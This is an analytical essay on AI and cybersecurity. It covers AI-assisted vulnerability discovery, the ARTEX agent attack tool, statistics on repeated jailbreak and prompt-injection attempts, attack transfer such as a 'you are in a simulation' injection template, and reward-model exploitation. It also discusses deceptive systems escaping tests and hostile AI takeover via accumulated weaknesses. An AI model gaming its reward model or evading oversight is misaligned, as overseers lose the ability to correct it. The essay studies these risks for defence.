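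Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, an "army" of researchers immediately feeds them to AI models to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. These researchers report what they find, but criminals can use the same method to attack machines that don't have the update yet.

Defenders also need enough people to handle the reports. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours. For each report, somebody has to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to users. The reports improved curl's code, but there were so many that in October 2026 the team began handling all low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that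 more people could help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw, but says the team saw no way to avoid it.

Organisations can also safely install fixes only so quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh wants them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". But Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, warns that teams that rush testing will introduce worse bugs than they fix. He would rather divide networks into separate parts so that an attacker who exploits one flaw can't reach everything else. The two recommendations are compatible, but dividing networks also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

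### What is a head start worth?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders more time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave selected technology companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview before the public. OpenAI announced a plan for a trusted-access system in December 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme now gives vetted defenders a more capable cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with extra monitoring.

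Such programmes are slow to reach everyone who needs them. Stenberg signed the contract for access to Mythos, then waited weeks until someone else with access offered to run the scan for him. If the developers of one of the world's most widely used programs had this much trouble, many smaller projects presumably got nothing.

The head start ends at the latest when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because anyone can then run it without the developer's permission or monitoring. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed as well as the best closed models of four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months.

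A four-month gap would leave little time to repair the world's software. But the gap was wider in AISI's simulated networks, where models must carry out many steps in a row. GLM-5.2 did only about as well there as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI also cautions that the result does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Defenders might therefore have longer than four months for the hardest attacks and less for simple ones.

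Attackers also don't always have to wait for open weights, because they can trick a commercial model into helping them or steal someone else's access to it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation that Amazon discovered, in which attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more credentials.

### Record patching, and then ARTEX

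For several months, defenders seemed to have benefited more than attackers. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Evidence of a rise came soon afterwards and centred on ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents to break into computer networks. Its developer published it in July as a tool for authorised security testing, but the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and other hackers had been using it around the world since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

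ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users must connect it to one. They could use Claude or GPT, but most of the attackers' copies that investigators examined used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says attackers chose these models because they are capable, fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when someone presents the attack as a security test. Attackers who use jailbreaks have also turned to cheaper models with weaker protection.

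iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that hackers tried to get into more than 2,250 customer systems through a backup service, and that a security firm confirmed they had compromised at least 162. Some news reports gave the 2,250 figure as the number of breaches, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes clear that it counts attempts. In South Korea, police arrested seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Reports about a Chinese espionage group disagree even more widely. iAfrica gives at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200, while The Vanguard USA gives about 140 breached targets in 11 days.

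In December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it was seeing such tools more often. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* cites a New York Times report that China-linked hackers had probably used ARTEX to breach US government networks, including some at the FBI and CIA. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

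These individual cases can't show how much the total number of attacks has risen, and some of the attacks might have happened without AI. But together with CISA's observation, they make it hard to argue that attackers have gained nothing.

They don't refute Mozilla's argument, though. According to the same New York Times report, ARTEX floods its targets with attempts to exploit known flaws that the victims haven't patched. The FBI says it is especially effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. In many of these attacks, then, the attackers succeeded because the victim hadn't installed the fix for a known flaw. Finding flaws faster doesn't help such a victim and may even hurt them, since every published fix adds to the known flaws that a tool like ARTEX can try.

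### Why some experts expect attackers to win

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. According to Martin, Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. As in robustness research, attackers get a clear signal of success and defenders often don't. Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

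Chismon's argument is strongest for organisations that run software made by others, which are the kind ARTEX hit. It is much weaker for software makers, who can test a fix on a copy of the program before releasing it. This may be why the NCSC and Mozilla seem to disagree so much. Mozilla controls nearly every step from finding a flaw to sending out the update, while a government department depends on dozens of suppliers and can't switch everything off to repair it.

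Chismon doesn't think the imbalance is permanent. The NCSC is building AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, and he suggests that others start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports. But he considers the safety of autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further in August and said that AI had already shifted the balance from defenders to attackers. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack that exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under 10 hours. Unit 42's Sam Rubin estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days without AI. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such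 attacks, so it has an interest in alarming people, and one case can't establish a general shift. But the speed is in line with what the FBI reported three months later.

In *Scaling Intelligence*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that AI is hardening critical software faster than human teams could. But attackers need only one way in, he says, and organisations still buy and patch software at human speed. He leaves open whether defenders can keep up.

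Most optimists about defenders also expect a difficult period first. Mozilla tells other teams that they may have to put everything else aside for a while. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to models like Mythos would require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. If they are right, defenders could lose ground for some years and still end up ahead, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The events of 2026 fit the early loss of ground, but they can't confirm that defenders will end up ahead, because nobody has yet run out of flaws to fix.

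### From bugs to AI models

Some of this applies directly to AI models. A developer can attack its own model before release, as Mozilla did with Firefox, and has the same reason to hurry before open-weight models give everyone an equally capable attacker. Installing updates, the slowest step in software security, is largely unnecessary for users of models that a company hosts itself. When Anthropic or OpenAI improves a safeguard, all users get it at once, whereas a hospital may install a software update months late. Downloaded copies of open-weight models don't receive improvements automatically.

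Fixing a software bug is very different from fixing a jailbreak. A bug is a mistake in particular lines of code, so once a programmer has corrected them, the team can run the old exploit to confirm that it fails and read the new code to see why. Developers can't trace a jailbreak to a particular part of the model, so they retrain the model until it resists the examples they have. But they can't tell from the billions of parameters they adjust which similar attacks will still work. KataGo had this problem and kept losing to new variations on an old attack.

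Software bugs often have similar bugs elsewhere too, and researchers study curl's fixes to find them. But programmers can also search the code for repeats of a mistake, and sometimes they can rule out a whole class of mistakes. Stenberg estimates that 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17%, came from errors that a memory-safe programming language, such as Rust, would most likely have prevented. Rewriting curl in such a language would also prevent future errors of the same type. Training offers no comparable way to rule out a class of attacks on a language model, except within the narrow guarantees of certified robustness.

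Fixing a bug also seldom makes software worse at its main job, whereas hardening a machine learning model can. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an antivirus program based on machine learning, which gets worse at detecting new malware when its developer hardens it against deception. Mozilla did not have to make Firefox worse at displaying web pages to fix all 271 of its vulnerabilities.

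## Do repeated tries and many targets favour the attacker?

Retraining a model can stop a known jailbreak but can't show that no others remain, so a small share of attacks will probably keep succeeding. A common saying in computer security is that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attempt. This depends on several assumptions, and some of them fail in ways that help the defender.

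### The arithmetic of trying again

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63.2%, and with 10,000 it is 99.995%.

Real models resist attacks better than the formula predicts. The table compares its predictions with prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for two later models, reported on Schneier on Security.

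| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) examined jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests and found that the formula worked for each request separately. The average success rate over all requests rose more slowly, because the easy requests succeeded early and later tries went to the hard ones. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on one target in ten and never on the other nine. The average p is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries on each target will break only about 10% of them, instead of the 63% the formula gives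 for that average.

More tries can keep raising an attacker's success rate, even if slowly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the difficulty of requests follows a beta distribution, a flexible bell- or U-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The share of requests that the model still resists after n tries then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is small if many requests are very hard. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two later figures in the table imply an α of about 0.25, which would give a success rate of about 79% at 1,000 tries. This estimate is rough because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates do not follow a clean power law.

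Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single tries can mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeating a try adds nothing unless either the prompt or the model's response varies.

Repeated tries seem to help some attack methods less than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that tools that refine a prompt step by step had most of their successes early. But in the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and successes against each model grew roughly linearly. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, 0.5% of 12,000 attempts succeeded. Those successes covered only 13 of its 37 scenarios,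 which again suggests that vulnerability varies a great deal between targets.

### When failure has a price

The formula treats failed tries as free. Suppose each try costs c, a success brings in g, and a failure costs the attacker a further f, for example through a lost account or the risk of arrest. An attempt is worth making if

p × g > c + (1 − p) × f

If a try costs 10 cents, a success brings in $1,000 and failure costs nothing more, the attack pays whenever its chance of success is above 0.01%. If each failure costs another $5, the chance has to be above about 0.5%. A defence that lets 0.1% of tries succeed is therefore too weak in the first case but strong enough in the second. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) concludes that a rational attacker will always attack, however slight the chance of success, if failure carries almost no penalty and the reward far exceeds the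 costs.

Alarms can help more than a higher price. Suppose a share d of failed tries gets the attacker shut out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 0.1%, this gives:

| Share of failures that shut the attacker out | Chance of ever succeeding | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 1% | 9% | 91 |
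| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 |

The defender gains the advantage once a failed try is more likely to end the attack than a new try is to succeed. A defender who notices only one try in a hundred still stops this attacker 91% of the time.

Attackers who lose an account can often open another. If 10% of failures close an account, the attacker gets about ten tries from each one and needs about 100 accounts, or 1,000 tries, to succeed once. At $20 an account, this costs about $2,000, which is too much for a fraud worth $1,000 but trivial for a government. Identity checks at sign-up raise the cost.

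Repeated requests also put honest customers at risk of losing their accounts. If a harmless request sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time and one alarm closes the account, a customer who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing the account. A developer will therefore usually wait for several alarms before closing an account, which gives attackers more tries.

Closing accounts is much less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. They can leave instructions on a website and wait for other people's agents to read them. The defender can block the website, but the attacker can cheaply set up another.

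### When an attack takes many steps

An attack with ten steps, each of which succeeds half the time, works about 0.1% of the time. Each step is also a chance to notice the attacker. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, therefore reverses the saying, arguing that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. If each step has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who completes all ten goes unnoticed only 11% of the time. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* makes a similar case for catching intruders in the early steps of an attack.

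This protection depends on failure sending the attacker back to the beginning. An attacker who can try each step up to seven times will complete all ten steps 92% of the time, in at most 70 tries. Alarms matter partly because they prevent these retries.

More reliable AI agents also weaken the protection. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which would require an average success rate of about 96% per step if the steps were independent. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which would require about 98%. A gain of about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the success rate of an attack this long.

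The reversed saying fits a long break-in much better than a jailbreak, which can be over in a single exchange. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) acknowledges that short intrusions are harder to detect, but considers their brevity good for the defence because the intruder has less time to do damage. This benefit is small if one answer or one payment does all the damage.

Most serious misuse, though, would take more than one answer from a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific kind of help, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of help. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get through one step of a plan and need a different jailbreak for the next. A company that hosts the model can also look for suspicious patterns across the attacker's conversations.

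### One model, a great many copies

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different AI agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance a year of being compromised by an attacker. About ten will be compromised in a typical year, and practically never all 1,000 at once. If all the companies use the same model and one exploit works on every copy, most years pass without a compromise, but about once a century all 1,000 are compromised together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared model makes the worst year far worse. It also gives attackers more reason to search for an exploit, since a single one works against every company.

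However, a company that hosts a model can protect every copy with one fix. Anthropic's Fable 5 is an extreme example. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government placed export controls on it after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had to comply at once and disabled the model for all customers. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July.

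The same reach means an overreaction harms many users. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration exploit. All of Fable 5's users still lost access to it for almost three weeks, and The Decoder reports that the new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often than before.

Attacks that beat one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they did well against weaker models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants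 could adapt an attack from one model for use on another, which may have inflated these rates. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that attacks transferred well in an earlier contest, and warns that different AI systems could fail together. A customer who uses two companies' models as a precaution may therefore get less protection than expected.

Open-weight models weaken alarms that rely on spotting repeated attempts. If the victim's agent runs on such a model, an attacker can practise 10,000 times on a private copy and then send the victim one email that usually works. The defender sees only that email, instead of thousands of clumsy attempts. Nobody can recall the attacker's copy, so it remains available for practice even after the victim has switched to a better model.

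*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) warns that attackers can also develop universal jailbreaks on open models and use the same inputs on closed ones. It finds that attacks on a model's inputs can transfer where attacks on its internal representations fail, so some attacks that work on a private copy are useless against other models. The Qwen results suggest that practice on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong closed one. More robust open models would be safer to use, but they could also be better for practice, because the attacks that beat robust models transfer best.

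### Bono's model of many attack surfaces

An attack surface is a place where an attacker can try to get in, such as an inbox, a browser or a supplier's login. A large organisation has many. *The Adversarial Discount* (James Bono, 2026) examines whether having many attack surfaces must favour the attacker.

In his model, one attacker and one defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker gains from a breach, the defender loses from it, and each pays for its own investment. The chance of a breach on one surface is

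q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens attacks, d is the defender's investment, and s is the supply of warning signals the defender can act on. The effectiveness of the defender's AI, δ, falls as the attacker invests more, because the attacker directs that investment against whatever defences are in place. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The discount also means that the more defence there is, the more the attacker gains from learning to evade it.

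Now suppose the defender has N surfaces. In Bono's most pessimistic case, the staff can handle a fixed number of signals, so each surface gets s/N. If a share γ of what they learn on one surface is useful on each of the others, the effective signal per surface is

(s/N) × (1 + γ(N − 1))

When γ is 0, this shrinks towards zero as N grows, until each surface is about as exposed as if the defender had spent nothing. When γ is 1, it equals s however many surfaces there are. The table shows the result for the illustrative values q₀ = 20%, h = 2 and δds = 9.

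| Surfaces | Breach of a given surface, signals kept separate | Breach of a given surface, signals fully combined | Breach somewhere, signals kept separate | Breach somewhere, signals fully combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 21% | 5% | 90% | 39% |
| 100 | 31% | 5% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Bono's main result concerns what he calls the arms race ratio, which compares the effect of a little more attacking AI with the effect of a little more defending AI. At the start of the race, it equals

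R₀ = αN / (δ₀s × (1 + γ(N − 1)))

where α is how much the first unit of attacking AI strengthens attacks and δ₀ is the defender's effectiveness before the attacker adapts. A value below 1 favours the defender. With separate signals the ratio grows in proportion to N, and with fully combined signals N cancels out. In that sense, combining signals removes everything the attacker gains from extra surfaces. It doesn't make the defender safe, as the last column shows, because 100 well-protected surfaces still give the attacker 100 chances.

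Combining even a few signals helps the defender. In this example, the chance of breaching a given surface never rises above 21% if γ is 10%, compared with a limit of 33% if γ is 0. Bono also considers defenders whose capacity to process signals grows with the number of surfaces, as it might with automated systems. If these defenders combine signals, extra surfaces move the ratio in their favour, which is one way automation could help defenders more than attackers.

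Outside the formal model, Bono argues that defenders will divide their money badly. A company that strengthens its own protection partly diverts attackers to its neighbours, who respond by spending more themselves, so together they overspend on private protection. They also spend too little on sharing warnings. Suppose 100 companies could each spend $1 million to share what they see, and each contribution saved every company $50,000. A contribution would be worth $5 million to the group but only $50,000 to the company that paid for it, so nobody would contribute. Bono acknowledges that he hasn't derived this result from a model with many defenders. His argument is compatible with companies spending too little on security overall.

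### Does the model fit attacks on AI?

A company that hosts a model is close to Bono's best case, because it can use an attack on one customer to protect all the others, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Companies share much less information with each other. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has promised to tell the US government quickly about significant ones. A common scale would make warnings easier to share, but would not ensure that companies share them. For private copies of open-weight models, s is zero for the developer, who therefore has nothing to combine.

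The argument about overspending applies only partly to chatbots. Strong safeguards on one chatbot send criminals elsewhere only if a less protected one can do what they want. If none can, the safeguards benefit everyone.

AI agents are more exposed on some surfaces than on others, although Bono assumes equal exposure. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. An attacker who can choose will target the graphical interface, so a company may gain more by closing its most exposed surface than by combining signals from all its surfaces.

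The model also assumes that breaches of different surfaces are independent, but agents that run on the same AI model share its weaknesses. Signals also help only if defenders have time to act on them. Bono notes that when attackers compromise a supplier, combined signals can't prevent the compromise from spreading to its customers and help only with what the attackers do next. Similarly, a warning about a successful jailbreak comes too late to block the answer, though it may protect against the next attempt.

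Where signals do arrive in time, Bono expects attackers to adapt. Complicated attacks across many surfaces leave more traces, so a defender who combines signals well may push attackers towards simpler, less powerful methods. He thinks states pursuing a valuable target would simplify their attacks rather than give up.

### How many successes are too many?

Suppose a service faces 10,000 attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. About ten will succeed. If each success is a fraud that costs $500, the yearly loss is $5,000, which a bank would treat as a cost of doing business.

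If one success could help someone start an epidemic, the same defence would be almost worthless. To keep the chance of any success in a year down to 1%, p would have to be a thousand times lower, about one in a million. Even then, the chance of at least one success over a century would be 63%.

Developers already set different standards for different harms. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block all requests for help with ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems. It says these classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, though separate ones cover some of these areas. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, accepting that it would turn away many legitimate users at first, and later narrowed it.

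Showing that a defence meets the stricter standard is also much harder. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, testers would need to see about three million independent attempts fail, and those attempts would have to be as good as real attackers'. Even if all 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, testers could have concluded only that p was below about 0.025%. A bank can learn its failure rate by counting its losses, but nobody can accept enough catastrophes to measure their rate that way.

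## What happens if robustness comes late or never?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* estimates an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives before anyone has solved adversarial robustness. Even if defenders eventually win, attackers could fool AI systems in the meantime, including some that developers would be using to train successor systems.

### Protecting a system while it is still vulnerable

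If robustness is solved late, Gleave and McLean expect early transformative systems to need protection from outsiders during a vulnerable period, which they compare to childhood. They think developers will also have to protect their helper models from the systems they are training.

Gleave and McLean consider the first problem "challenging but solvable". The strictest option would be to train the system on computers with no outside connection, although this is awkward if the system has to interact with the world to learn. A milder option is a sandbox that only a few approved people can use.

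Both options work best while the developer keeps the system to itself. But developers earn money by selling access, and most of the attackers in earlier sections reached AI models through ordinary accounts, emails and websites. So protecting early systems from outsiders may be technically easy but cost the developer a lot of revenue, especially if robustness takes years and a competitor is willing to sell access sooner.

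Isolation can't solve the second problem. Developers can limit what the new system learns about its helper model, but they can't separate the two completely, because the helper has to examine what the new system does and influence its training.

### How a system learns to use its judge's mistakes

The simplest helper is a reward model, which stands in for human judges during training:

1. An AI model writes several answers to each question, and people choose the ones they prefer.
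2. The reward model learns from these choices to predict how much people will like an answer, and expresses this as a score.
3. The system in training writes many more answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Suppose people usually prefer thorough answers, and the reward model has learned to overrate length. Some of the system's early answers will be needlessly long. These score highly, so training makes padded answers more common. The scores keep rising even after people start to like the answers less. Training favours whatever scores well, so this can happen without the system understanding the reward model or intending to deceive it.

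More training makes this worse for the same reason that repeated tries help an attacker. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand so badly that the answer scores above every good one. The table shows what happens if a developer picks the highest-scoring answer from a batch.

| Answers in the batch | Chance that the winner is a badly overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
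| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A reward model that is right about 99.9% of answers is good enough for choosing the best of ten, but among ten thousand there will probably be several it gets wrong, and it is likely to pick one that it overrates. Training a system on the reward model's scores also makes the system produce more of these overrated answers, so they soon stop being rare.

Real reward models have given high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore usually penalise the system for moving too far from the model it started as, and train it to maximise

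average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the system in training, π₀ is the original model, KL is a measure of how different their answers are, and β sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the answers similar to those the reward model learned to judge, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

Replacing the reward model with people doesn't entirely remove the problem. In one experiment that Gleave and McLean mention, a system learned in training to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

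### Which helpers are most at risk

Gleave and McLean rated five ways of using a helper model. Their ratings are subjective.

| Use of the helper | System's ability to exploit it | System's incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work too complex for them | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which the system copies examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
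| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system has the strongest incentive to fool its helper when it is trained to maximise the helper's rating of its work. A system trained by imitation is rewarded only for matching examples, so it gains little by fooling a judge, but its abilities stop at roughly the human level. A model that consults copies of itself has good reason to avoid questions that would lead them into error. But it may have very good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole chain of questions.

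An auditing tool is safer if developers use it only after training, because the system can't practise against it. But developers are unlikely to throw away a very expensive system because it failed one audit. They will probably adjust the training and try again, which makes the audit part of the training process even if nobody meant it to be. Suppose an audit catches 90% of unsafe systems, and each new version is unsafe in a fresh, independent way. The chance that an unsafe version passes within ten rounds is about 65%.

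### Does frequent human feedback make robustness unnecessary?

Replying to Gleave and McLean's essay on the online forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed that training with human feedback needs a robust reward model. He argued that the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the system currently gives. If the system starts to exploit a mistake, people will see the bad answers and mark them down, which corrects the reward model. Greenblatt therefore regarded poor robustness as a problem of sample efficiency, or how much human feedback it takes to get good results. He believed that larger models needed less feedback and that companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce the amount further.

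He also doubted that the failures would be dangerous, because a system that exploits its reward model mostly just does its job badly. Such exploitation should also show up early, because it doesn't take a clever system. In the essay's example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for a crash, but it mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers are on the road signs. The car will waste its passengers' time, but it still has an incentive not to crash.

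Gleave mostly agreed that in ordinary training, where people keep correcting the reward model, the problem comes down to sample efficiency. He thought that at worst the system would go from one mistake to the next and end up useless, but probably not very dangerous. He still had three objections.

First, people might have to give an enormous amount of feedback. If each correction teaches the reward model a general lesson, the number of corrections might grow in proportion to the complexity of the task. If people have to correct almost every mistake separately, it might grow exponentially. For example, 30 corrections could be enough for a task with 30 features that each matter separately, but people would have to make about a billion if every combination of features needs its own correction. KataGo's training was closer to the exponential case, since the program had to learn variations on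 one attack more or less individually.

Gleave's second objection is that some tasks produce answers too complex for anyone to check, so nobody can mark them down. Greenblatt thought his argument also covered methods in which AI systems help people judge, such as debates between models. Gleave suggested a possible compromise, where the AI helper would output "I don't know" when an answer looks suspicious and leave it to a slower method. That may be easier than judging every answer correctly, but the helper would have to detect the answers that would fool it, and researchers haven't solved that problem either.

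His last objection was that even temporary mistakes could do lasting harm. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, part of the system may come to work against its developers, and later corrections might teach that part to avoid detection instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this. Gleave first picked it as his central concern but later said it didn't feel central to his view.

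Greenblatt also pointed out that a newer method, direct preference optimization, trains a system on people's choices without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the method makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it, because it derives from the same goal of maximising a score while staying close to the original model.

The research agents described in an earlier section provide some evidence for each side. They kept finding new ways to game their scores, but people could recognise the cheating because the tasks were simple enough to check. Greenblatt's argument is convincing for work like this but much weaker for work that no person can check, which is where developers will most want help from transformative AI.

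### Could capable systems repair themselves?

An AI system that can do robustness research could in principle do it on itself. Gleave and McLean say that a well-intentioned but exploitable system wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could fix its own weaknesses. In a LessWrong discussion, Gleave added that if a practical solution exists, transformative systems will probably improve themselves until they are robust. The vulnerable period might then be short.

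This would be good if the system had good intentions, but it would make a system without them harder to test. In another LessWrong reply, a commenter pointed out that developers might be able to use a weakness to get a deceptive system to reveal something it is hiding. Such tests stop working once the system has repaired itself. Gleave agreed that weaknesses could provide an early warning, but thought there might be little time between a system becoming dangerous enough to need such tests and becoming capable enough to defeat them.

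Self-repair also works only if a solution exists and the system can recognise it. Automated researchers have so far been much better at raising scores on known tests than at showing that a defence will hold against new attacks. If a system wrongly reports that it has fixed itself, its owners might remove other protections and leave it more exposed than if they knew it was vulnerable.

### Damage that builds up gradually

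Another commenter thought that the arrival of transformative AI was the wrong dividing line. As companies automate more of the economy, they will build it partly from AI systems and software that have weaknesses. Some organisations, such as certain banks and intelligence services, will be careful, while others will leave obvious holes. The commenter argued that companies are likely to leave exploitable holes open when they don't know about them, when the losses go unnoticed, or when nobody currently finds them worth exploiting.

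When weaknesses go unexploited only because attacking them costs too much, a system can look secure until that cost falls. Suppose an economy contains 100,000 weaknesses, each of which would bring an attacker $500 but cost $1,000 to exploit. Rational attackers ignore them, so nobody pays to fix them. If automation then cuts the attacker's cost to $280, all 100,000 become profitable at about the same time. Attackers can make $22 million after costs, and defenders have years of neglected repairs to do at once.

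Machine learning systems are particularly likely to accumulate such weaknesses. According to CSET's *Securing AI*, patches for these systems often only partly fix a weakness, while adding significant cost or reducing performance. Vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch at all, so CSET recommends that people who disclose a weakness put more emphasis on limiting the damage than on patching.

The commenter listed five ways in which accumulated weaknesses could matter, and they have different deadlines:

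- A developer's method for making an AI system safe fails because attackers or the system itself exploit a weak component.
- A hostile AI system that would otherwise have been containable uses the weaknesses to take over.
- Businesses keep exploiting one another, or the public, in ways that nobody notices or has a reason to stop.
- Criminals and terrorists use the weaknesses to cause damage.
- Countries use them against each other in a major war.

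For the first two harms, the critical moment is when an AI system first becomes capable of taking control. That could happen when AI can do a quarter of economically important tasks, half a year after it can do all of them, or never. The other three harms have no obvious critical moment, because the stakes rise gradually as more work is automated. A solution that arrives shortly after transformative AI could therefore be too late for some of these harms but in time for others.

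### Why robustness might never come

If better machine learning helps attack and defence about equally, the AI systems of 2040 could easily resist every attack from 2020 and still fall to attacks invented in the 2030s. This is why Gleave and McLean treat a constant balance as a natural default. That default fits the record of image classifiers and Go programs reasonably well, but a long stalemate can end, as it did in encryption.

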